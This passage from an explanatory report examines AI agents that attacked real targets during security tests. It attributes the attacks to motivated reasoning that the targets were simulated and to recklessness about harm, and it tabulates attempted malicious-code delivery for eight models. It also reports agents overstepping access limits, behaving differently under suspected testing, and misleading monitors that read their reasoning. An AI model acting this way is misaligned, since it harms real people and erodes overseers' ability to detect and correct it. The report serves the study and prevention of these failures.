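Järviniemi and colleagues favour *motivated reasoning* as the explanation, in which the agent reaches whatever conclusion allows it to continue. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common, found in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants have these files too. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely whether the maintainer is real or simulated should not change a belief, but Mythos 5 treated the file as a sign of simulation. Every invalid argument the researchers found favoured simulation.

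As an attack went on, Mythos 5 also became more likely to say, when asked, that the maintainer was simulated. Another model, which the researchers used to judge what the agent had observed in these runs, found that the new observations were evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and evidence for a link in only one. A correctly updated belief state would usually have shifted toward the maintainer being real.

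Anthropic found a similar bias in its own incident. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual results without the preceding context were much more likely to conclude that the results came from a real system. In July, Anthropic had said that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

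Anthropic also describes *recklessness*, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. An agent that gives no weight to harm has no reason to act differently if its target is real. In several places, when Mythos 5 saw signs that it was on the real internet, it noted that its next step would work either way. In AISI's replication, models reasoned about real-world harm in 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model. In the other runs, the model never raised the question of harm and so had nothing to rationalise, which means motivated reasoning can't easily explain those attacks.

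A third possibility is that alignment training carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. This would explain why the model's answers and actions disagreed. The gap appeared in six of the seven models in the main comparison when researchers asked whether a real person would be harmed, and was clear in three when they asked only whether the maintainer was real.

The causes of these tendencies remain uncertain. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded false conclusions that helped to complete tasks, but they had little information about the training. Anthropic, which had more information, found examples of biased reasoning in training runs, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single root cause. The task probably contributed, since AISI's instructions in some runs wrongly implied that no solution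 existed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

Two other models in Anthropic's assessment behaved similarly for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model mistook the real internet for a replica, then stopped once it identified the mistake. Stopping may have been luck, because the model continued in most reruns.

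### Whether the agent was looking ahead

None of these investigations tested for lookahead, although some of the behaviour suggests it. The summary in AISI's case ranked the next steps and included a fallback if the maintainer did not respond. Inventing people achieves nothing until they help to get the code accepted, much as blocking the camera earned nothing until the agent pushed in the boxes. In a wider set of simulated tests, when Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles, which it had sometimes anticipated without encountering them.

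A written plan is weaker evidence of planning than the plan inside the Sokoban network, where changing the plan changed the route. Mythos 5 may have been trying one idea after another and recording them in a familiar format. One of the 16 clarifications stated that the planned attack would not lead to the hidden data. An agent that was comparing outcomes and believed this would have had no reason to continue. Mythos 5 may have continued because it disbelieved the clarification, or because it was simply following the list of next steps.

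Researchers could test this by changing only that statement or reversing the order of the list. Järviniemi and colleagues combined the clarifications at random and reported the overall effect, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

### When the agent suspects a test

Researchers can't safely repeat an attack on real people, so they study it in simulations. An agent that realises it is in a simulation may behave worse because it expects no harm, or better because it suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for both effects by running eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had an authorised target, and the researchers recorded whether the agent tried to deliver malicious code to anyone else.

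| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Runs in which its reasoning stated that the results of its actions were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra was right that the results were fabricated, so its 32% figure may overstate what it would do on the real internet, but the attacks were still outside its instructions. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because 153 of its 200 runs reached the text-length limit before they were due to end.

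Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in 2% of runs, although it identified the test's purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to situations the newer models take to be real.

Mythos 5's suspicion that it was in a simulation is a poor explanation for the earlier result with 16 clarifications. Only 9% of the replicated runs show it considering whether its results were simulated, but it attacked in all 25 of those that included every clarification. Models also sometimes mistake real work for a simulation. OpenAI has reported signs of this in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even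 when the model says that nothing is real.

### Counting incidents and catching them

Less serious cases have occurred outside cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes agents that exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around limits on access to data and web pages. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. These cases add to the known kinds of failure but don't show how often such failures occur.

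Even a very large search may not provide a reliable incident rate. For its September assessment, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, selected 9.2 million for closer review and found four serious incidents across seven runs. Dividing seven by the total would be misleading, because in most of the transcripts the agent had no comparable opportunity. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four incidents.

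AISI is adding tighter network controls, monitoring during tests, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. AISI (2026) argues that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

Monitors can also be wrong about hidden state. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. Monitors that read the agent's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. In AISI's incident, the first warning was unusual network traffic, a signal that did not depend on the agent's account of its actions.
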